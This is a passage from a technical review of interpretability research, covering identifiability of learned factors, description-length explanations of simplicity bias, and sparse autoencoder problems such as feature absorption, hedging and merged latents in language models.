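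The penalty breaks the rotational tie because it depends on direction. For two weights whose squares add up to 4, the penalty is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, if one weight is 2 and the other is 0, but 2 × log₂ 3, or 3.2 bits, if both are √2. The length of a Gaussian code depends only on the sum of squares, so it is the same in both cases. Olshausen and Field note that their penalty is, apart from a constant, the code length for independent weights with a sharply peaked, heavy-tailed distribution. But the data have to be sparse too. In a round Gaussian cloud, every rotation puts just as many points near the axes, so no choice of elements makes the code shorter.

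They also tested the method on artificial images made from a few active pixels, gratings or small wave patterns, and it recovered the right elements each time. Gratings cover the whole image, so recovering them shows that the method does not always produce localised elements. The right elements for the photographs weren't known, so those results couldn't be checked in the same way, and their resemblance to neurons is a different kind of evidence.

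### What it takes to recover the factors

Identifiability theorems avoid the impossibility result by restricting the kind of model considered. They show that any two models of that kind that produce the same data must have the same factors, apart from order and scale. The classic case is independent component analysis, where the data are a linear mixture of independent factors, at most one of which is Gaussian. More recent theorems relax linearity but make other assumptions instead.

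Some results assume additional observations. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) recounts that one can recover the factors from pairs of observations that share some of them. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes results that use a known label for each observation. These results require the factors to be independent given the label, and the factors' distributions to change enough from one label to another.

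Interventions, which change one factor at a time, are another source of information. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) explains why they can matter for language models. If a method recovers only linear mixtures of the concepts, adding the vector for one concept may change all the others. Separating the concepts requires, for each one, pairs of samples that differ only in that concept.

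Simon and colleagues rely on assumptions instead of extra observations. They assume that small changes in different factors alter the picture in directions at right angles to each other, and that changing several factors together has no effect that changing them one at a time would not reveal. The factors must also either be independent, with at most one Gaussian, or have bounded ranges in which every combination can occur. The researchers trained 720 models on artificial data, with and without a penalty that enforces the right angles. All the models fitted the data about equally well, but those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors, while those with it often recovered them almost perfectly.

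Simon and colleagues restrict the generating process and Locatello and colleagues do not, so their results are compatible, although Simon and colleagues present theirs as a challenge to the impossibility theorem. The restriction can also leave more than one sensible set of factors, and the "true" set then depends on how someone sampled the pictures. In pictures of a horizontal bar, moving the left end and moving the right end change different pixels, so these two factors meet the right-angle condition. The bar's centre and width, which are the same two numbers after a 45-degree rotation and some rescaling, also meet it. The condition on combinations then favours the ends if the program varied the ends freely, and centre and width if it varied those.

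For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the main extra assumption is sparsity. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the data determine the features when each data point contains at most a fixed number of them and their directions are nearly at right angles. There can be more features than dimensions, and if their number is unknown, the theorem identifies the smallest set. The theorem does not show that an SAE will find these features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that an SAE fully recovers the true features if it has enough latents, the features' directions do not reinforce one another, and the features are so rare that almost no input contains more than one. The published GPT-2 SAE has 65 active latents per token, which suggests that language models are far from this case.

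Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, set a more modest goal, which is for two training runs to agree. Their theorem guarantees nearly the same dictionary and the same active latents, apart from order and sign, if both SAEs satisfy these conditions:

- The reconstruction error is small on almost every input.
- The directions of latents active on any two inputs, taken together, are nearly at right angles.
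- Latents occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together.
- The amounts of the active latents vary enough within each combination.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data, and the two runs could still agree on the wrong features.

In practice, agreement was limited. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time, on the small language model Pythia-160M. When they matched the latents of two standard SAEs, the overlap corresponded to about 23 of the 40 active latents. Letting latents take negative values raised the overlap to about 31 but slightly increased reconstruction error. A version with a more powerful encoder had the lowest error but also the least overlap, about 22. SAEs of this version agreed almost perfectly on synthetic data made from random, independent directions. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the training process,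 rather than the encoder's design, is the remaining obstacle on real activations.

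## Simple and complex cues: what the shortest code drops when data are few

The shortest description may leave out a feature even when the features are easy to tell apart. The shortest two-part code includes a feature only if the feature saves more bits in the data than it adds to the model. When data are few, a real and useful feature may not save enough bits to be included.

### When a complex cue is worth describing

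In this invented example, a sender transmits yes-or-no labels for pictures that the receiver already has. Without a model, each label takes 1 bit. A model that uses cue 1 takes 100 bits to describe and reduces each label to 0.5 bits. A model that uses cue 2 takes 1,000 bits to describe and reduces each label to 0.2 bits. For N examples, the totals are 100 + 0.5N and 1,000 + 0.2N bits, which are equal at 3,000 examples.

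| Examples | No model (bits) | Cue 1 (bits) | Cue 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 1,020 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,100 | 3,000 |

Below 3,000 examples, the shortest code omits cue 2, even though cue 2 is always the better predictor. The two codes are equally long when the number of examples equals the difference in model length divided by the bits cue 2 saves per example. If cue 2 took 2,000 bits to describe, this crossing point would move to about 6,300 examples. If cue 1 were less reliable and left 0.65 bits of uncertainty per label, it would move to 2,000 examples.

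The shortest code is especially likely to drop features that matter only occasionally. Donoway and colleagues point out that a rule for rare inputs improves average prediction only in proportion to how often those inputs occur. A rule that saves 1 bit on 1% of inputs saves 0.01 bits per example on average. If the rule takes 1,000 bits to describe, including it shortens the total only after 100,000 examples. Until then, the shortest code omits the rule, however reliable it is on the inputs it covers.

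### Digits, colours and watermarks

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) uses this trade-off to explain simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. For example, a network that sorts photographs into water birds and land birds may rely on whether the background contains water, and then misclassify a water bird standing on land. On the paper's account, the network had too few examples to justify the longer description of the birds themselves.

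They tested this on an artificial task made from a set of 280,000 handwritten digits. A network had to decide whether the digit in a small colour image was at least 5, and each image could contain three cues:

- The shape of the digit determines the label, except that the researchers can flip a chosen share of the labels.
- The digit is red or green. In one "environment", red goes with the label "5 or more", and in the other, green does. Colour therefore predicts the label only if one environment is more common.
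- The rightmost column of pixels contains a watermark, a random pattern from one of two banks, with one bank for each environment. To work out the environment from the watermark, a network has to memorise the patterns in both banks.

In Scenario A, there are no flipped labels or watermarks, and 75% of images come from one environment. Colour predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, which leaves 0.81 bits per label to encode. Shape can predict it perfectly but takes longer to describe. The theory therefore predicts that networks will use colour when they have few examples and shape when they have many.

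In Scenario B, the environments are equally common, the researchers flip 15% of the labels, and each bank holds 50 patterns. Shape now predicts the label correctly 85% of the time, leaving 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label. The watermark identifies the environment, and environment and colour together determine the label exactly, including the flipped ones. The theory predicts that the network will switch from shape to this more complex rule as data increase. The switch would make the network less robust, because the rule fails in a new environment with unfamiliar watermarks.

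Marty and colleagues call the complex cue the watermark, but in the data as they describe it, neither the watermark nor the colour predicts the label on its own. They predict it only in combination, as with two fair bits and their xor. So even here, where the researchers designed every cue, the "feature" that the shortest code selects is a rule about two properties.

### Estimating the length of a cue

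Nobody can directly count the bits in a concept such as "digit shape", so Marty and colleagues estimated them from how quickly a network learns it. For each cue, they shuffled all the others so that only that cue could predict the label. They then trained new networks on larger and larger samples and used each network to encode the next block of labels, which is called prequential coding. They took the model's length to be the number of bits this code used beyond what the final network would have needed for the same labels. If the loss were 1 bit for each of the first 100 labels, 0.6 bits for each of the next 400 and 0.5 bits from then on, the length would be 100 × 0.5 + 400 × 0.1 = 90 bits.

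To get the code length per example, they measured each network's loss on new images with all the cues intact. They also considered networks that had only partly learned a cue, such as one that picks up the rough geometry of digits, because a rough version might give the shortest total code length at some dataset sizes. For each size, they predicted the cue whose best version had the shortest total.

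Separately, they trained networks on the intact data and measured which cue each network used. They tested the networks on images in which only one cue predicted the label. They also shuffled one cue at a time across the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. The observed transition was the dataset size at which shuffling one cue began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other.

### Predicted and observed transitions

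In both scenarios, the networks changed their main cue at about the predicted size. In Scenario B, their reliance on shape peaked at intermediate sizes and then declined, so more data did make them less robust. Marty and colleagues also varied the noise in the cues and the number of watermarks. Noisier colours led to an earlier switch to shape, and larger watermark banks delayed the switch away from it. (One of their figure captions gives the opposite direction for the banks, apparently by mistake.) Across all configurations, the correlation between predicted and observed transitions was 0.976. The plotted points also lie close to the line where the two are equal, which a high correlation doesn't guarantee, since it could be just as high if every prediction were half the true value.

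This is good evidence that the theory predicts which cue a small network will use, but the researchers measured description length by training the same kind of network whose behaviour they wanted to predict. A "simple" cue is therefore one that such a network learns from few examples. The result shows that learning curves for separate cues predict which cue a network uses when they compete, but it does not show that networks minimise description length in a code chosen independently of them.

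Simplicity bias may also have an explanation that does not involve description length. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang et al. (2026) derive the progression from simple to complex solutions using the path that gradient descent, the usual training method, takes through the space of weights. Both accounts could be right. Marty and colleagues tested only small networks with two hidden layers, because estimating each description length requires training many networks from scratch.

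### Abrupt and gradual switches

At the transition, the ideal compressor switches completely from the old cue to the new one, but the networks shifted gradually. Marty and colleagues suggest that near the transition the networks may partly use the complex cue while still benefiting from the simple one.

An explanation chosen by MDL could therefore omit a feature that the network still uses. Suppose a researcher used the shorter of the two codes in the invented example to explain a network trained on 3,500 examples. The explanation would include only cue 2. If the network still relied partly on cue 1, the explanation would fail to predict its mistakes on pictures where cue 1 was misleading.

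Part of the mismatch arises because Marty and colleagues considered only models that use separate sets of features. They acknowledge that an ideal compressor might combine features if able to. In the invented example, suppose that a model with both cues takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.15 bits per label. Its code becomes shorter than cue 1's at about 2,860 examples, and cue 2 alone is never the shortest option. Cue 1, which appeared to be discarded at 3,000 examples, therefore stays in the shortest description. But below about 2,860 examples, the shortest code still omits cue 2, which a network might already have begun to use.

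Averaging over models can also make the switch less abrupt. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes a language model's behaviour as a weighted average of a memorising and a generalising solution, with weights that depend on each solution's loss and complexity. However, if a solution's weight halved with each extra bit of total length, the mixed period would be short. In the invented example, cue 2 gains 0.3 bits on cue 1 with each new example, so it would outweigh cue 1 by nearly 1,000 to 1 just 33 examples after the crossing. The paper also assumes a power-law relation between loss and dataset size, so its weights need not change this fast.

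Networks can also keep a simple cue long after they have learned a better one. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained networks on lists of +1s and −1s. In one experiment, the label was the product of ten of the numbers, and the product of four others matched the label 90% of the time. The networks learned the simpler product first. After they had learned the harder one, a separate group of neurons kept computing the simpler one, and the weights from these neurons to the output stayed stable. When the two products matched only about 60% of the time, the simpler one gradually faded.

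The loss formula that Qiu and colleagues give helps to explain why. Suppose the hard cue adds 5 to the log-odds of the correct label and training goes no further. If the cues agree 90% of the time, the loss is lowest when the simple cue adds about 1.1 when it is right and subtracts 1.1 when it is wrong. The network then gives the correct label a probability of 99.8% when the cues agree and 98.0% when they disagree. Because it chooses the correct label either way, shuffling the simple cue would not reduce its accuracy. A test based on accuracy would therefore miss the simple cue, even though it affects every prediction. With the hard cue's contribution fixed, using the simple cue shortens the code by only about 0.004 bits per label. If the cue took 100 bits to describe, the shortest code would omit it until there were about 26,000 examples.

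A network can contain a cue without using it. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that training suppresses features that a classifier does not use, but that researchers can often partly recover them from its activations. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) adds that a cue can affect the output before it becomes easy to read from the activations. Establishing whether a network uses a cue therefore requires a causal test, which should measure the network's confidence as well as its accuracy.

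### Compressing labels and describing a network

The evidence from the digit task supports the claim that training behaves like compression, but it doesn't establish that the shortest description of a trained network lists the network's features. Marty and colleagues already knew the cues and built a candidate model for each, so they needed description length only to choose between the models. Someone studying a language model has no list of features to start from and wants the search for a short description to produce one.

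Other evidence that training resembles compression has the same limitation. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual next-token prediction loss is equivalent to a prequential code length, and that minimising it reduces both the error and the complexity of the model that a network implicitly learns from its context. Yang and colleagues trained 540 image classifiers and measured how many more bits a prequential code needed to encode the labels than a code based on the finished network. This number correlated at 0.92 with the gap between the classifier's loss on new images and on the training images.

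These are measurements of whole networks. Yang and colleagues note that every bit of a prequential code goes to encoding a label, so no part of the message is set aside for the weights. For the same reason, no part is set aside for features.

Describing the activations directly can also leave out a feature. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a network that learned two separate yes-or-no tasks, one with a simple linear rule and one with a complex nonlinear rule. It performed both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the simple feature explained more than 50% of the variance in the activations and the complex feature only about 5%. Training the network on the complex task first narrowed the gap, so the variance a feature explains partly reflects the order of learning.

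Sparse autoencoders minimise squared error, and *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) points out that this favours high-variance features and may neglect others that the network needs. A description allowed to lose 10% of the variance, one of the tolerances in the experiments on DINOv3, could omit the hard feature entirely. Ayonrinde and colleagues' procedure can partly guard against this by setting its error tolerance according to the network's own loss, which would reveal the omission if enough of the test inputs depended on the hard feature.

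## Features that often occur together: merged units in a calculation and in language models

Even a feature that saves enough bits to be included in the shortest description may not get its own unit. If two features often occur together, one latent for the combination can make the description shorter than a separate latent for each.

### Two features, two or three latents

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with two yes-or-no features, A and B, which add the directions v_A and v_B to the activation vector when present. An SAE can describe this vector with two latents, "A" and "B", which are both active when both features are present. It can also use three latents, "A only", "B only" and "both", where "both" has the direction v_A + v_B. At most one of these three is active at a time. The two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, but the one with three latents has a lower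 L0 if A and B sometimes occur together.

Suppose each of two features, A and B, is present in 10% of inputs. Let H(p) be the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. The latents "A" and "B" take 2 × H(0.1), or 0.938 bits per input. The alternative is three latents, one for both features together and one for each feature alone. If the features are independent, both are present in 1% of inputs and each is alone in 9%, so the three latents take 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01), or 0.954 bits. If the features occur together in 8% of inputs, each is alone in only 2%, and the three latents take 2 × H(0.02) + H(0.08), or 0.685 bits.

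| Latents and code | Bits if A and B are independent | Bits if they co-occur in 8% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| "A" and "B", separate codes | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| "A only", "B only" and "both", separate codes | 0.954 | 0.685 |
| Either set, one joint code | 0.938 | 0.680 |

L0 is lower for the three latents even when the features are independent (0.19 against 0.20). Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore argue that description length can limit unnecessary latents, but it does so only when the correlation is weak. With these frequencies, the three latents have the shorter description once the correlation reaches about 0.16. Both features are then present in roughly 2.4% of inputs, and B is still absent from three-quarters of the inputs that contain A.

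The last row of the table shows that compression by itself doesn't favour the merged latent. As with the earlier pairs (A, B) and (A, A xor B), a joint code takes the same number of bits for either set of latents. Separate codes for "A" and "B" are longer because the sender cannot use the presence of A to predict B. When the features co-occur in 8% of inputs, these separate codes take 0.258 bits more than the joint code, while separate codes for the three exclusive latents take only 0.005 bits more.

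These figures leave out the decoder, which has to store an extra direction for the third latent. In GPT-2, a direction is 768 numbers, so at 8 bits each it takes 6,144 bits. Using three latents saves 0.253 bits per input in the correlated case, which offsets those extra bits after about 24,000 inputs, far fewer than researchers normally use to train an SAE.

### Birds and other animals

Some features form a hierarchy, in which one implies the other. Every bird is an animal, for example, but not every animal is a bird. Suppose 20% of inputs involve an animal and 5% a bird. Here are three ways to encode them:

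- **"Animal" and "bird", with separate codes.** These take H(0.2) + H(0.05), or 1.008 bits.
- **"Bird" and "animal but not bird", with separate codes.** These take H(0.05) + H(0.15), or 0.896 bits.
- **A tree code.** The sender transmits "animal" first, and "bird" only if "animal" is active. This takes H(0.2) + 0.2 × H(0.25), or 0.884 bits.

The tree code is the shortest of the three and keeps "animal" whole. Ayonrinde and colleagues only calculated this saving and did not train an SAE with a tree-shaped dictionary. Selecting by sparsity would rule the tree out, because its L0 is 0.25 and that of the exclusive latents is 0.20. (Their formula for the tree's L0 would give 0.45, apparently because it adds the probability of a bird given an animal, not the overall probability of a bird.)

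However, the comparison changes both the latents and the code. A sender with the exclusive latents could also send "bird" first, and "animal but not bird" only if "bird" is inactive. That also takes H(0.05) + 0.95 × H(0.158) = 0.884 bits. So a conditional code removes the disadvantage of a whole "animal" latent, but gives no reason to prefer one.

With separate codes, the shortest description always excludes birds from the "animal" latent if animals appear in no more than half of inputs. The "bird" latent takes the same number of bits either way, and H(p) falls as p falls below one half, so making the "animal" latent rarer always saves bits. Unlike the case of A and B, this does not depend on a correlation threshold. Replacing sparsity with description length would therefore not prevent this kind of exception unless the code also changed.

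Independent features can also merge. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of three colours and three shapes. An SAE could have six latents, one for each colour and shape, with two active at a time, or nine latents for combinations such as "blue square", with one active at a time. If all nine combinations are equally common, coding each latent separately takes 5.51 bits in total for the six latents and 4.53 bits for the nine. Separate coding doesn't use the fact that only one colour and one shape occur at a time. A code with one field for colour and another for shape would take only 3.17 bits, the same as a single field for all nine combinations.

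### Words that begin with S

Language contains many hierarchies like that of birds and animals. The word "short", for instance, always has the property "starts with S". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used first letters to test whether SAEs keep the general feature whole. They gave Google's Gemma 2 2B examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", then asked for the first letter of another word. They examined SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a published collection of SAEs for this model. They also trained their own SAEs on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

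First letters are a convenient test because the right answer is known for every word. For each letter, the researchers trained a linear probe, a classifier that learns a direction in the activations from labelled examples. They then found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. None of the SAEs matched the probes at identifying first letters.

One SAE had a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean it was active on every word beginning with S and no others. But it was inactive on "short", even though the model can spell that word. A latent that responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar variants was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction (1 means the same direction, and 0 means at right angles). That was only about a fifth of the main latent's similarity,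 but the "short" latent was about five times as strong, so it supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

The researchers then set the "short" latent to zero to test its causal role. This sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S over other letters, and no other latent had nearly as large an effect. When they first removed the probe's direction from it, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

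In what Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate in particular cases, and a more specific latent supplies the general feature's direction instead. They regard absorption as a harmful form of feature splitting. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one latent in a small SAE. Ordinary splitting can be harmless. For example, "starts with L" had split in one Gemma SAE into a latent for capital L and one for lower-case l, and a person who found both could still identify the words beginning with L. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still appears to represent the whole feature.

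To measure how often this happens, the researchers used the following procedure:

1. Find the main latents for a letter, starting with the best one and adding another as long as it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are inactive.
3. For each word, estimate how much setting each active latent to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter.
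4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect is at least 1.0 ahead of the next, in the units of the model's output scores, and its cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Rates were higher in wider and sparser SAEs and varied considerably between letters. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) later followed this approach in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* and measured a rate of 0.49 for a standard SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

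The procedure probably underestimates absorption because it misses cases where several specific latents share the general feature's direction, or where the main latent is still weakly active. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, so changing the original word's activations has little effect.

### How the sparsity penalty leads to absorption

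Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without increasing the reconstruction error. Their argument can be applied to birds and animals. Let a be the direction for "animal" and b the direction for "bird", at right angles to each other and each of length 1. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

- The "animal" latent's encoder measures a − δb, and its decoder adds a.
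- The "bird" latent's encoder measures b, and its decoder adds b + δa.

If the input is an animal other than a bird, the "animal" latent has strength 1 and the reconstruction is a. If the input is a bird, the "animal" latent has strength 1 − δ and the "bird" latent has strength 1. The reconstruction is then

(1 − δ)a + (b + δa) = a + b

which is exactly right for any δ. But the total strength of the latents on a bird falls from 2 with no absorption to 1 with full absorption. With animals in 20% of inputs and birds in 5%, the average penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.20 (before multiplying by the penalty's weight).

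The saving in the proof is somewhat larger than usual because the "bird" latent's decoder direction grows longer as δ increases. Many SAEs fix the length of every direction at 1. The "bird" latent would then need a strength of √2 at full absorption, so the total strength on a bird would fall from 2 to only about 1.41, which still lowers the penalty.

Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on artificial data with four features, using four latents so that each feature could have its own. When the features were independent, training recovered all four. When one feature could occur only with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped being active on inputs that contained both, which shows that absorption does not require spare latents.

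Absorption can also occur without a perfect hierarchy. In another experiment, the narrower feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent had a strength of 1 when only its own feature was present and 0.67 when both features were. Absorption also appeared in an SAE that has no sparsity penalty but limits the average number of active latents. Using one latent instead of two for a pair of features leaves another available to reduce the error elsewhere.

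### The "Einstein" latent

If specific latents contain pieces of more general features, it should be possible to take them apart. Leask and colleagues did this to test whether SAEs find "canonical units", a set of features that is unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no feature can be divided further). Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that a large enough SAE might find such a set.

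To test completeness, Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching, which inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If a latent reduces the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, it adds information missing from that SAE. If it increases the error, it probably duplicates something already there, and the researchers can remove the similar latents before inserting it. They applied stitching to eight SAEs for GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used cosine similarity to predict which latents were new. For GPT-2, they counted a latent as new if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

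By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 SAE were new compared with an SAE half the size. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's squared error averaged 3.29 on inputs where this latent was active and 2.70 on other inputs. This difference was about twice as large as the larger SAE's. The smaller SAE was therefore missing features, not just describing the same ones too coarsely.

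Many of the other latents were more specific versions of latents in the smaller SAE, as expected from feature splitting. But some resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, which suggested that the larger SAE had both split and combined features.

To look for simpler features within latents, the researchers trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, with four active on average, and was trained on 49,152 directions from a GPT-2 SAE. It decomposed the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for a rugby latent included sports, Ireland, and words starting with R. The meta-latents for initial letters are consistent with the findings on absorption, where the latent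 for "short" contained part of the "starts with S" feature.

To check these decompositions, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of one SAE latent's meta-latents and five possible descriptions of that latent. It chose the right description 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This is evidence that the meta-latents are related to the original latents, but the test is fairly easy because the four wrong descriptions came from random latents. Knowing that a latent involves science and Germany would help rule out most alternatives, even though it doesn't fully describe Einstein.

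The meta-SAE explained about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest may be specific to individual latents, or the meta-SAE may have been too small or too sparse to describe it. The meta-latents also come from an SAE, so they may not match individual features either. "Scientist" might divide into "physicist", "chemist" and so on, or contain parts of more general features.

Leask and colleagues conclude that smaller SAEs are incomplete and that larger ones contain latents that are not atomic. They doubt that simply training larger SAEs will find canonical units, though they do not claim that such units cannot exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task. Description length could make that choice less arbitrary, but the calculations for A and B show that a dictionary with the shortest description can still contain latents that divide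 into simpler ones.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues tried to preserve general features by changing the training objective. Their Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which must reconstruct the activations without help from the latents outside it. In their main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, the dictionaries consisted of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents, and all 65,536. Training minimised the sum of the five reconstruction errors.

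In a Matryoshka SAE, the smaller dictionaries can't use the specific latents that appear only in the larger ones. Bussmann and colleagues give an example from a model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one that responded to female words, including the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the two names had separate latents, and the general latent did not respond to them. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had latents for the names, but it kept a general latent that responded to female words, including both names.

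On Gemma, the researchers compared the Matryoshka SAE with a standard SAE at an L0 of 40:

| Measure | Standard SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train than the standard SAE, and a language model could label its latents about as well. It also did better on tests that remove the latents for one concept and check whether classifiers lose that concept without losing others. These classifiers are separate from the language model being studied, so the tests show that the SAE separates information, but not that the model divides it the same way when using it.

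The Matryoshka SAE keeps general features but compresses less well. It has the same dictionary size and L0 as the standard SAE, so the simple formula L0 × (B + log₂ D) gives both the same length if their latent values need the same precision. But the Matryoshka SAE has a larger error, so it would probably need more active latents, and therefore more bits, to match the standard SAE's error. Choosing the shortest description at a fixed error would then mean choosing the standard SAE, despite its much higher absorption rate.

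### Too few latents, or the wrong number active

Nested dictionaries have their own weakness, because an SAE with too few latents merges features for a different reason. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on data with two features, a general feature and a more specific one. The general feature was present in 25% of inputs, and the specific feature was present in a fifth of those and no others. Ideally, the latent would have represented only the general feature, but it also included the specific feature's direction at about a quarter of the general feature's strength.

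Mixing the features reduces the squared error. If the latent represents only the general feature, it misses the specific one in 5% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.05. In a simplified version without the SAE's constant offset, the best mixture contains 0.24 units of the specific direction for each unit of the general one, and has an error of about 0.038. The mixture slightly increases the error when the general feature occurs alone, but reduces it by more when both occur. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent the mixing, since the mixed latent is active on exactly the same inputs as the unmixed one.

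The researchers call this feature hedging. It also occurred when the features were merely correlated, but in that case a strong enough penalty could prevent it. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and increasing the penalty made no difference. An SAE with two latents recovered both correlated features correctly.

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs and continuing training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift along the new one's. They measured these shifts and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. For Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much greater in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained even with 65,536.

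The innermost dictionary in Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment had 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging was worst. The hedging experiments indicate that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. Adjusting the weight given to each nested dictionary in training can balance the two problems but doesn't eliminate either. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise concludes that nested training doesn't fully solve the problems of SAEs, and tries to make the latents less redundant and more stable.

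The number of active latents (L0) matters as well as the size of the dictionary. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that setting L0 incorrectly makes SAEs learn incorrect features. This could happen with features A and B if they occur together in 8% of inputs and separately in 2% each, and an SAE has two latents but may activate only one per input. If the latents are "A" and "B", the SAE misses one feature whenever both are present, so the average squared error is 0.08. If they are "both" and "A", the only errors occur when B is alone. The "both" direction can reproduce half of B's squared length, so the average error is 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01. Under this limit, the merged dictionary has one-eighth of the error, even though the SAE has enough latents to represent each feature separately.

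L0 also made a large difference in the first-letter experiments. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have latents that were usually right when active but missed many words, while latents in SAEs with a high L0 detected more words but were also active on many wrong ones. The best L0 was about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and about 50 to 100 in the second half. But it differed between letters, and for rare letters such as Z the lowest available L0 was best. A single L0 may therefore be too high for some features and too low for others.

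Mencattini and colleagues' theorem on mixing also covers limits on the number of active latents, and Nelson and colleagues' guarantee of agreement excludes latents that always occur together.

### Equally sparse explanations that conflict

A dictionary with merged or overlapping directions can also describe the same activations in more than one way. Suppose it contains d₁, d₂ and a third direction d₃ = d₂ − 3d₁ (leaving aside the rescaling that would give d₃ a length of 1). Then

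d₁ + d₂ = 4d₁ + d₃

Both descriptions use two latents and produce the same vector, so they have the same L0 and error. If d₂ and d₃ have different labels, one activation vector has two different explanations, and the usual criteria for SAEs don't favor either. In this sense, the explanations from a standard SAE can be incoherent.

The conflict is easy to overlook because an SAE's encoder produces only one set of latent values for each input. But another encoder could produce different values for the same decoder. One could choose the description with the smaller total strength, which is 2 here rather than 5. But that adds a third criterion, and it isn't clear why one should add up the strengths and not, for example, their squares.

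One proposal replaces L0 with description length, which also accounts for how common each value is. If d₁ has a strength near 1 in a quarter of its activations and near 4 in one of every 64, encoding these strengths takes 2 and 6 bits respectively. The description d₁ + d₂ is then shorter, as long as d₂ and d₃ take similar numbers of bits.

This can settle many ties, but the frequencies depend on the encoder. An encoder that regularly chose 4d₁ + d₃ would make a strength of 4 common, so its code would become shorter. The comparison would then have to use each encoder's total length over a whole dataset. Two totals could still be equal, as they are for rotated Gaussian factors.

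### Is a merged latent a mistake?

In Ayonrinde and colleagues' example, an input with both features has the activation vector v_A + v_B whether or not the dictionary contains a "both" latent, so these vectors alone can't show whether "both" is a real unit of the network. That depends on what later layers do with them. If the effect on the output is the effect of A plus the effect of B, a "both" latent combines two functional units. But if a later neuron is active only when both features are present, the network uses the combination itself, and a latent for it describes part of the computation.

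For first letters, the evidence suggests that the exception for "short" comes from the SAE. The probe's direction identifies "short" as well as other words beginning with S, and removing that direction from the "short" latent eliminated the latent's effect on spelling. The model seems to represent the first letter of "short" in much the same way as it does for other words.

Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the letter the model named by setting the main latent for the correct letter to zero and activating the main latent for another letter. With the best SAEs in layers 7 to 9, the average effect was substantial, but the model's answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption could explain this, since a specific latent might still supply the original letter for some words.

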